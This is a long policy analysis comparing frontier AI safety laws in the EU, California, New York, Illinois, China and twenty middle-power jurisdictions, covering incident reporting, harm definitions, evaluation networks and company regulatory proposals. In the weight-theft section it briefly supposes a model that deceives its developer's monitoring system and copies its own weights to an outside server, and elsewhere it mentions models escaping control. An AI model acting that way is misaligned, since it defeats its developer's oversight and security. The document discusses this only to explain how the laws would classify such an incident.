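| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
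| Internal deployment | Risk assessment throughout development and use (Code) | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency accepts |
| Dates | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

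The European threshold covers many more models than the state thresholds do. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in any of the three states. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, and warn that hundreds of models could pass the EU threshold within a few years. They urge the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise the AI Office could spend much of its time on models that are no longer near the frontier.

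The American revenue test has the opposite weakness. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but earns only $200 million a year is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must publish basic facts about its model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a framework. The penalty clauses in all three states name only large frontier developers, so the start-up faces no fine under them if it fails to report an incident. Its reporting duty therefore lacks a consequence, the last of the four elements that Schwab and colleagues look for in an enforceable reporting duty.

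Penalties also differ widely. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Repeated violations could bring California's total closer to that figure, and a lawsuit may damage a company's reputation more than the fine does. Still, a large developer will often find that a $1 million penalty costs less than delaying a release.

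Only Illinois requires an outside audit. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of compliance with its section on frameworks and transparency, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes these as safety audits of frontier models. A developer could therefore follow a weak framework exactly and receive a clean report. The audit should still make it harder for a company to break its own promises, since no regulator can easily detect such breaches from outside.

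All three states' laws also cover models that a company has not released. Developers must send officials confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. California lets developers choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the state's agreement. In the EU, the Code calls for lighter assessments throughout a model's life, but the main deadline for a full assessment is when the model is placed on the market. That deadline may never apply to a powerful model that a company keeps for its own research.

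None of the four regimes was designed around AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act does not legally define "agent". When one company builds an agent on another's model, EU law treats the model and the agent as separate objects with different providers, and the systemic-risk duties fall on the model's provider. The state laws also place their duties on whoever trained the frontier model, so a firm that only connects the model to bank accounts or power stations has no duties under those laws.

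### A theft of model weights

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer selling its model in the EU and all three states discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights. Nobody has been hurt so far.

If the developer has signed the EU Code, it has five days to send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The Code lists the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the five-day period. The developer must report the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and its own response, as far as it knows them. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

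The clearest European duty to report stolen weights is in the Code, which is voluntary. A developer that has not signed it is bound only by the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so the developer could argue that a theft which has not yet harmed anyone does not qualify.

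California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words, and the theft of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Without such harm, the developer does not have to file an incident report. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies only to critical safety incidents. If the developer learned that the thief was planning to attack a hospital, these laws, read literally, would still not require it to warn anyone until somebody was injured.

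The result changes if the model deceives the company's monitoring system and copies its own weights to an outside server, although the weights could be equally dangerous in either case. The California, New York and Illinois laws all count this kind of deception as a critical safety incident, even without an injury, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would have 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. It would have 72 hours to report it to the office in New York's Department of Financial Services and to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois.

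The same deadlines apply if a human thief later uses the weights to injure someone. By then, officials will have missed the period when a warning would have been most useful, although the European regulator might have known about the theft for weeks.

A state could still learn of the original theft by other routes, though both depend on someone other than the company acting. Each framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights, so a break-in might show that the developer had broken its own security promises and expose it to a fine. In California, an employee responsible for such risks could also tell the Attorney General if the theft created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

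Incident reporting is a good example of rules that have converged in form but not in effect. All four regimes have a reporting system with a named recipient and a deadline, but for one of the events that security specialists fear most, only one regime would produce a prompt report.

### Different definitions of harm

The gap over stolen weights reflects a wider difference in what the laws are trying to prevent. The California Legislature defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

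- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. The EU defines systemic risk much more broadly. The term covers significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, provided the risk is specific to the most advanced models and can spread widely. The Code requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

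The two approaches agree on the best-known dangers but differ on less obvious ones. A model that manipulated millions of voters would concern the AI Office, but it would fall outside California's definition unless it also caused deaths or huge property losses. California's definition also excludes harm that builds up through thousands of small incidents, because it counts only the harm from a single incident. Even their coverage of cyberattacks differs somewhat. If a criminal directs a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the model arguably has meaningful human oversight, so the attack may not count in California however much damage it does.

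California's narrower definition makes it easier for a company to tell whether a risk is covered and leaves a prosecutor less to argue about. The European definition can adapt to dangers nobody has listed yet, but competent assessors could disagree about whether a model threatens "society as a whole". A developer that wants one framework for both markets must cover the broader European list and still test its models against California's numerical thresholds.

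These differences also limit what officials can learn from each other. California's count of critical safety incidents and the EU's count of serious incidents would measure different things, even if every company reported perfectly. From January 2027, California must publish anonymised and aggregated information about its incident reports each year. If readers compare it with European figures, a low number may only reflect a narrow definition.

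### What California still has to decide

SB 53 left many practical choices to the officials who would carry it out. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines those choices a year after the law passed. It describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims.

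They single out three early decisions California must make: which companies the policy should cover, how detailed those companies' frameworks need to be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. The first will come up every year from January 2027, when the state's Department of Technology must start recommending whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, although only the legislature can change them.

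The second decision matters most for enforcement. The duty to comply with a framework will mean little if California accepts one that describes its thresholds in general terms. But if officials demand precise tests and safeguards, companies may have to revise their frameworks each time the science changes, and some will remove promises they are no longer sure they can keep. The statute offers little guidance, since it requires only a description of the company's approach.

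Singer and colleagues also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, build up the organisations that can test models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The stolen weights show why the need for incident information is urgent. Singer and colleagues bring several perspectives to the subject, and some have since taken jobs that give them an interest in the outcome. One joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another joined Anthropic.

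A developer may eventually be able to replace some state reports with a federal one. California and New York can each designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows those rules will satisfy the state requirement. The developer would still have to send New York a copy of each report. Illinois accepts only federal rules that also include an equivalent outside audit. None of the three states lets a report to the EU replace its own, so a company with a qualifying incident must meet each deadline separately.

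### China's route

China regulated AI services before it turned to the risks of the most capable models. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, companies need a security assessment and an algorithm filing if their public services could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies complete both before launch, and officials can delay a product that does not satisfy them. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer publishes its report when it releases a model and needs no approval.

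Technical standards provide the details. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", and others include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of personal rights. Companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. They must also show that the model refuses questions it should refuse. A later national standard built on this document.

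A separate set of Chinese rules, in force since September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated content. Users must be able to see or hear some of the labels, while others sit in the file's metadata, where software can read them. The EU AI Act also has rules on marking synthetic content, so the two systems overlap. But the EU's marking rules are in a different part of the Act from the duties on systemic risk, and neither set of labelling rules has much to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

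Chinese rules therefore overlap only partly with Western frontier rules. Chinese and European regulators both expect companies to test a model before the public can use it, and both can examine the results. But the Chinese filing system has no computing threshold, so it can apply to a modest chatbot, and it does not require a company to publish its own capability thresholds and then follow them. The 2023 measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a developer's internal deployment of its most capable model, which the American states specifically address.

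Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and misuse in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, dangers that Western frameworks emphasise. The framework is guidance, so companies do not break the law by departing from it. China's binding rules mainly cover content and public services, whereas the binding duties in the American state laws cover only catastrophic risk.

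China's general cybersecurity rules, which a comparison of AI laws alone would miss, may still require the fastest report of stolen model weights. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a cybersecurity incident that officials would grade as "relatively major" or worse. The grade given to a model theft would depend on the damage and the data involved.

### Federal policy and the future of the state laws

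The United States has no federal statute that requires frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. IAPP reported in December 2025 that a White House executive order sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and reduced federal broadband funding. Such an order can direct federal agencies, but it does not repeal state laws. Overriding a state law requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

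New York and Illinois went ahead despite the threat. Governor Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two months later, the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The bill had Republican sponsors in both chambers. It advanced days after President Trump cancelled a federal plan to vet frontier models, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*.

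In November 2026, Singer and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still grappling with questions that California had begun to answer. California's SB 53 was in force, and the laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect within weeks. The voluntary White House accord does not replace these state laws, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation.

Congress could still override the state laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The second exception could matter even if Congress does nothing, because the federal government can negotiate such contracts company by company. California and Illinois have also barred their own cities from passing similar rules for frontier developers.

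## Whether middle powers are adopting the same rules

Middle powers host no frontier developer, so they have to deal with models that foreign companies have already trained, and they can neither license nor tax those companies. If they were adopting matching rules despite this, a developer would face much the same duties wherever it sold a model. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues tested whether the rules match by mapping those of twenty jurisdictions provision by provision. Their study is the most direct evidence so far on whether governments are converging.

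### How the mapping worked

The sample consists of the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. Mistral is based in France and Cohere in Canada, but outside estimates put both companies' models below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The team chose the twenty partly for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read, so the results describe only these jurisdictions.

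Five researchers searched statute books, official gazettes and the websites of ministries and regulators for anything published by 30 July 2026. They collected "instruments", which range from acts of parliament to guidelines, national strategies and bills. An instrument qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI, or if it contained rules aimed at risks specific to such models. The researchers left out defence, where states often keep the rules secret, and most voluntary commitments by companies. They then extracted every provision in four areas:

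- **Risk assessment:** duties to assess dangers serious enough to disrupt a whole sector or cause a major incident.
- **Evaluation and verification:** duties to test what a model does, or to check claims about it.
- **Prohibitions:** bans on particular uses, abilities or outcomes, along with any means of detecting a breach.
- **Incident reporting:** duties to notify someone after serious harm has occurred.

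The researchers coded each instrument's legal status separately from each provision's wording. This matters because a ministry can write "must" in a guideline that creates no legal duty. Most of the 94 provisions they coded as "must" requirements are outside binding law. The researchers counted a "should" as enforceable soft law only if the issuing body had enforcement powers.

The dataset also includes 205 "confirmed absences", cases in which a researcher completed the full search for one area in one jurisdiction, found nothing, and had an outside expert check the results. Most legal trackers list only the rules that exist, so a reader cannot tell a country without a rule from a country nobody examined. The absences are less certain than the positive findings, since a better search could still find something.

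### Similar subjects, little binding law

The 101 instruments contain 382 provisions in the four areas. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three areas, which is substantial convergence in form. But only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

Even the figure of sixteen is generous, because it includes Chile, whose only instrument is a bill that has been before the legislature since 2024. Only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area: Australia, Brazil, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom.

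The number of documents a government publishes is a poor guide to how much it requires, as five of the jurisdictions illustrate.

| | Instruments | Provisions | Binding provisions | Provisions on incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 12 | 2 |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Israel | 3 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

All twelve of the United Kingdom's binding provisions come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the company that provides a general-purpose model. Brazil's come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules, including a resolution that governs how courts use AI. A count of binding provisions therefore still overstates how far these countries have converged with the EU on rules for frontier developers.

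Governments have mostly assigned AI governance to existing institutions. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 governing bodies, such as ministries, financial supervisors and data protection authorities. About four in five existed before they took on AI, and 29 of these older bodies still have no formal AI mandate. Governments created only 31 specifically for AI. Four of those 31 have enforcement powers, or would have them: the European AI Office, two bodies in the Emirates and a Kenyan office proposed in a bill.

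The researchers built their four areas partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. They usually made one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline can add more to the counts than a short statute. AI models helped extract about 80 percent of the records, although a researcher checked each one against the original text. The finding that no binding duty is triggered only by a near miss is weaker than the others, because such a duty would not have qualified as incident reporting. None of these problems is likely to explain why only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding.

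### Four differences between the regimes

Schwab and colleagues identify four main differences between the regimes. The first is whether an organisation faces any consequence for failing to report an incident. Of the 27 provisions on reporting, 19 set no consequence, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are European, and the third gives Brazilian courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI in the judiciary. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents. India is deliberately leaving penalties out of its planned national incident database to encourage people to come forward.

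Governments also differ in whether they write a general AI law or add AI to the rules for a particular industry. A quarter of the instruments cover a single sector. Adding AI to existing rules lets a bank regulator act quickly, because it already supervises the banks and has a channel for their reports. But the existing rules also determine which events banks must report. If an AI model misjudges thousands of loans without causing a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction, the bank may not have to report anything. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has partly closed this gap by telling firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion.

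A third difference is who tests the models. The EU requires providers to do it. In the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, the state builds its own testing capacity and companies take part by agreement. Singapore and India publish voluntary test methods. Australia and the United Arab Emirates rely on bodies that already had power over the organisations concerned, such as government purchasers and the Emirati central bank. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on its findings.

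Provisions on evaluation are common, but only six of the 136 are binding. According to the paper's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of Korea's AI statute as a duty on the company that built the model, which makes Korea the only exception. Two-thirds of the 136 provisions allow or require organisations to assess themselves, and most don't specify what result would count as a failure.

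Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern how people use AI, 24 concern what an AI system is able to do, and 13 concern outcomes. A regulator can test for a banned capability before release, but it can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. None of these prohibitions covers offensive hacking ability, which triggered OpenAI's highest threshold in 2026, and only one covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

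Regimes that address the same danger may still require different things. On loss of control, Emirati ethics guidance rules out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales calls for kill switches and limits on self-replication, and India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. The EU Code specifies when a developer should not proceed. A developer could satisfy any one of these without satisfying the others.

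Schwab and colleagues attribute the four differences to the institutions each country started with rather than to disagreement about what matters. That is plausible given how many old institutions they found, but a study of legal texts cannot show why governments made their choices. A government might also leave out a binding duty because it wants to attract AI companies. A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada prefers sector-by-sector rules because its policy prioritises commercialisation.

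### Japan and South Korea

Japan has no binding law in the dataset, but its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI sets out detailed requirements. Officials use check sheets that call for testing and conformity assessment, and they verify a system before it goes into use and again after a major update to the underlying model.

The Japanese interviewee who said companies read ministry guidance as "obey" cited the screening of telecommunications suppliers as the model case. The ministry issued guidance on national security without naming a company, but everyone understood which one it meant. Another interviewee described something similar in Chile, where the national consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. Each account comes from one interviewee,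 and the Japanese guideline applies only to companies that sell to the state.

South Korea, by contrast, places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models through its Framework Act of 2025 and Enforcement Decree of 2026. The EU is the only other jurisdiction in the sample that does so. The decree limits the class of high-performance models to those that meet all three conditions: more than 10²⁶ training operations, state-of-the-art technology and a sufficiently severe potential effect. The computing threshold matches California's but is higher than the EU's, so the class leaves out some models that have extra duties in the EU.

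Korea's statute also has gaps that readers could overlook because it is law. Neither the act nor the decree requires companies to report serious incidents. The only Korean reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, which set no fixed deadline and no penalty. The act's binding risk duties do not mention catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control. When the mapping ended, the government was consulting on a further notice for developers of high-performance models. That notice may close part of the reporting gap.

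Suppose ministries in Japan and Korea buy the same AI system, and it causes a serious incident. Under Japan's guideline, both the ministry and its supplier should report the incident, but Korea's act and decree contain no such instruction. Japan, which has no AI law in the dataset, therefore has the stronger reporting practice in this case, assuming the supplier treats the guideline as an order. For a model that no government buys, Korea's statute gives officials powers that Japan's guideline does not. A convergence score based only on legal status would be wrong about the first case, and a score based only on compliance would not show what happens when a company ignores the guidance.

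### The Brussels effect

EU law can affect countries that do not copy it. Under the "Brussels effect", companies follow EU rules worldwide because this is cheaper or easier than offering separate versions of a product. The theory has five conditions. The EU market must be attractive, and the EU must be able to write and enforce rules for it. Those rules must be stricter than other countries' rules and must not greatly change demand for the product. Companies must also find it hard to make a separate version for Europe.

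Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected the Brussels effect to be particularly likely among large American technology companies whose products the AI Act classes as high-risk. Their forecast is little guide to frontier safety, because they were writing about a draft of the Act, before the EU added most of its rules on general-purpose models.

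Direct copying of the EU's AI Act has been limited. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a think-tank commentary, describes Peru as the EU's most eager follower and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Even Peru is a weak example, because in Schwab and colleagues' data its only provisions on general-purpose AI are prohibitions in a criminal statute. Brazil's general AI bill has been in the legislature for more than three years. Korea has gone further. Its act shares the EU's risk tiers and transparency duties, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, a law-firm briefing from after August 2026. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025) concludes that the AI Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance than a Brussels effect, with jurisdictions trying different rules and learning from one another's results.

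The dispute about companies' behaviour is about the last of the five conditions. Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that companies can vary their AI compliance by market. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, made companies rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, which left them little reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it, giving European customers full risk assessments and other customers the minimum.

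Iradukunda (2025) draws the opposite conclusion about the EU Code of Practice, arguing that companies that sign it would apply its safety measures everywhere. The measures apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market is expensive. Christoph concedes that frontier models may be an exception if the EU requires changes to the model and specifies them early enough.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one distinguishes between kinds of measure. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes it for every user, and protecting its weights from theft protects people in every country. A company can more easily limit a filter around the model to one region, and it can restrict a risk report more easily still, even if the report describes the model that everyone uses. The EU Code might therefore give Kenyans a safer model without Kenyan officials ever seeing the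 evidence that it is safe. Iradukunda is probably right about changes to the model, and Christoph is probably right about the information that lets a government hold a company to account.

In 2026, Anthropic built text watermarking into its models worldwide to comply with the AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content, although many users objected. This was one real test of the Brussels effect. Slaughter and May caution that the company may just have been saving computing power, because running different models in different regions is so expensive. That explanation still supports the theory, because the Brussels effect depends on that expense. The case is limited, though, because a watermark does not stop a model from helping with an attack.

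A better test would need a costly safety measure that only the EU requires and that the company was not already using. Researchers could then run the same dangerous requests through the company's service in Germany and Kenya, before and after the measure took effect. If the model became safer in both countries at once, that would favour Iradukunda's view. If only the German service or the European paperwork changed, Christoph would be right. The comparison should include a company that has not signed the Code, since industry-wide progress could otherwise look like the effect of EU law. The AI Office can order a provider to reduce a risk, and its first such order could make this test possible.

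Companies' third option is to keep a product out of the market. Slaughter and May expects that some may delay or withhold features in Europe. The danger is greater for smaller markets. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, warns that developers might leave the United Kingdom if it required more than they already do, and says a Brussels effect is more likely than a London one. Kenya's bill would place mandatory duties on providers, but by itself it would give the country even less leverage.

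### Leicht's objection

Some critics think middle powers should stop trying to influence how companies develop frontier models. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (Leicht, January 2026) argues that a developer facing a truly burdensome EU rule could escape it by seeking the American government's help and using its own economic weight. Leicht thinks the safety chapter of the EU Code implements the AI Act effectively, but doubts that it adds enough beyond California's SB 53 to justify the effort.

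Leicht argues that EU rules in effect regulate development when a company cannot afford to lose the European market or build a separate product for it, although defenders can reply that the rules only set conditions for selling in Europe. The Brussels effect depends on the same mechanism, so a rule that spreads successfully also gives the American government more reason to fight it.

Leicht argues that the GDPR succeeded because officials worked out the details before leading politicians paid much attention. This is no longer possible with AI, Leicht says, because governments treat it as a matter of national power. Foreign attempts to control American developers also make it easier for opponents in the United States to attack safety rules as "European-style". Leicht recommends that middle powers instead prepare for the AI that others build, for instance by strengthening their defences against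 AI-assisted crime and planning for a shift of income from their workers to American AI companies.

Schwab and colleagues reply that these governments have already largely made this change. Most of their provisions concern how organisations buy, deploy and use AI, and the pattern remains when the researchers exclude every instrument that qualified only because it defined generative AI by its output. The researchers regard this as a different design, not a failed attempt to regulate models.

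The reply shows where governments have directed their rules, but it does not address much of Leicht's case. Leicht wants defensive technology and economic strategy, and the mapping excludes defence and does not cover policies for sharing AI's benefits. The reply also cannot show whether the EU would win a confrontation with a frontier developer. Anthropic's watermarking is slight evidence against Leicht, because the company complied with an unpopular EU rule. But holding back a profitable model would cost it far more, and the AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

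Schwab and colleagues also argue that countries can act on test results without waiting for a treaty. Eleven jurisdictions already have evaluation bodies, and almost all of them could benefit from a law that attached consequences to those bodies' findings. If a government used such a law to order a foreign developer to change its model, the developer might appeal to Washington or leave the market, as Leicht predicts. A government has much firmer control over its own hospitals, ministries and banks, and could forbid them to use a model that failed a national test. If several countries agreed on the same test, a developer might not want to lose their combined market.

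## Shared standards, joint testing and rival institutions

Countries can rely on a shared test only if they agree on how to run it and what the results mean. Since November 2024, ten governments have been working through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to agree on how to run tests. Companies and diplomats have tried other ways of reaching common practice, including a White House agreement, UN meetings and a new organisation in Shanghai.

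### The evaluation network

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network runs joint tests and writes guidance, but it has no power over developers.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have carried out three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a proof of concept on one model, in November 2024, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second, which checked how well models follow safety rules in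 different languages. In the third, Singapore led work on whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and the United Kingdom led work on cybersecurity. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the aim was to improve shared methods for testing agents. The participants named for the second and third tests do not include the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

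UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus and five open questions that the members published in February 2026. They concern automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. Members agreed that evaluators should define their objective in advance, publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, check transcripts for errors, and estimate uncertainty. Few scientists would dispute these points. Members had not agreed on whether a test should start from a theory of how an ability leads to real harm, how much evaluators should publish about dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole system instead of a model alone. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model would need answers to these open questions.

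The members also describe the network's purpose differently. UK AISI emphasises trust and a shared understanding of AI systems. NIST, the American standards agency, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It also calls the consensus "preliminary".

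The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guidance advises evaluators to check automated grading against human judgement, watch for models that were trained on the test questions, and avoid tests so easy that every leading model does well. It also distinguishes how testers obtain a model's answers from how they grade them, since testers might want to hold either constant.

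Suppose institutes in two countries put the same 100 biology questions to the same model. One uses a plain prompt and records 45 correct answers. The other spends a week improving its prompts and records 70. Under the guidance, both should grade by the same criteria, but they may use different prompts if one wants to measure how the model performs in ordinary use and the other the most it can do. If the second institute documents each change to its prompts, readers can see where the extra 25 correct answers came from.

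Neither institute could use the guidance to judge whether a result of 70 is dangerous, because it does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of how much a model helps real users. Companies' capability thresholds often depend on these tests. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns help to novices, and its "Critical" finding on Astra concerned a model acting with tools and little human direction.

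Members have begun to address some of the gaps. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian institute has argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding material such as weapons-related test questions. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

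### Safety frameworks and ISO standards

Other dangerous industries already have international standards for managing risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), an Oxford-led study, compares such standards with the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of the standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the main ones are ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI.

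The two kinds of document have broadly similar outlines. Both make named people or groups responsible and provide for outside advice. Under both, the organisation compares its findings with criteria set in advance, reduces the risk, and reviews its approach. However, the word "evaluation" can mislead readers because it has two meanings. ISO uses "risk evaluation" to mean deciding whether a risk is acceptable, while AI developers use "evaluation" to mean testing a model, which ISO would count as part of the earlier step of analysis.

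| Step | Risk management standards | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A procedure for finding foreseeable risks, including limits to what is known | Mostly a list fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Setting criteria | Based on likelihood and consequences | Capability thresholds, usually described in words |
| Analysing risks | Several techniques that complement one another | Mainly tests of the model |
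| Deciding what to do | Compare the risk with the criteria before and after adding safeguards | Compare the model's abilities with the thresholds; Microsoft also compares risk before and after safeguards |
| Reducing risk | Justify and plan the safeguards, then judge the risk that remains | List possible safeguards, rarely with a plan for applying them |

The most serious conflict is over the criteria. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. An AI capability threshold describes what a model can do, but not how likely a disaster then becomes or how many people it might kill. Nobody can therefore tell whether the same level means the same risk in two parts of a framework, such as OpenAI's "High" for biology and "High" for cybersecurity.

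The standards also have weaknesses. ISO reviews them only every five years, and they were written for particular applications, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents, and risk management standards seldom include independent testing. Some company frameworks use early warning signs to trigger deeper tests, which Ziosi and colleagues rarely found in general standards. A developer that replaced its framework with ISO 31000 would lose some useful precautions.

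Ziosi and colleagues recommend a new standard that combines the two. It would keep the frameworks' specific triggers and safeguards but require companies to justify their thresholds and link them to severity and likelihood. That link will be hard to make because developers have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the long records of flights and failures that aviation regulators can use. A numerical limit based on weak estimates could look more reliable than it is, though even a rough estimate would give outsiders something to challenge.

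### What the companies propose

In the five weeks to mid-July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. Amodei would give government the most power. He proposes a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could block a release.

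The agreement looks weaker in the companies' wider policy statements. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies' positions for a project co-led by the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology industry.

| Company | Before release | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block them | Yes, with safeguards for independence such as random assignment of assessors |
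| OpenAI | CAISI becomes the government's main tester; no position on whether it could stop a release | Yes, as a requirement of every state law |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to a new body | Yearly, by established audit firms |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator licenses models | Outside testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review; the government receives partly trained models and technical staff during training | Not mentioned |

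Industry would fund Google's proposed Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), and the government would supervise it. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements, and the government would have no general discretion to block the release. At first, auditors would mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process. This check is much like the one Illinois will require and has the same weakness.

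FARO might still provide the independent testing that Constantin describes if it accepted a developer's certificate only with outside test results. Without that condition, it would allow self-certification, which is quite different from independent testing. Meta's position conflicts more directly with the July plans, because Meta holds that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month.

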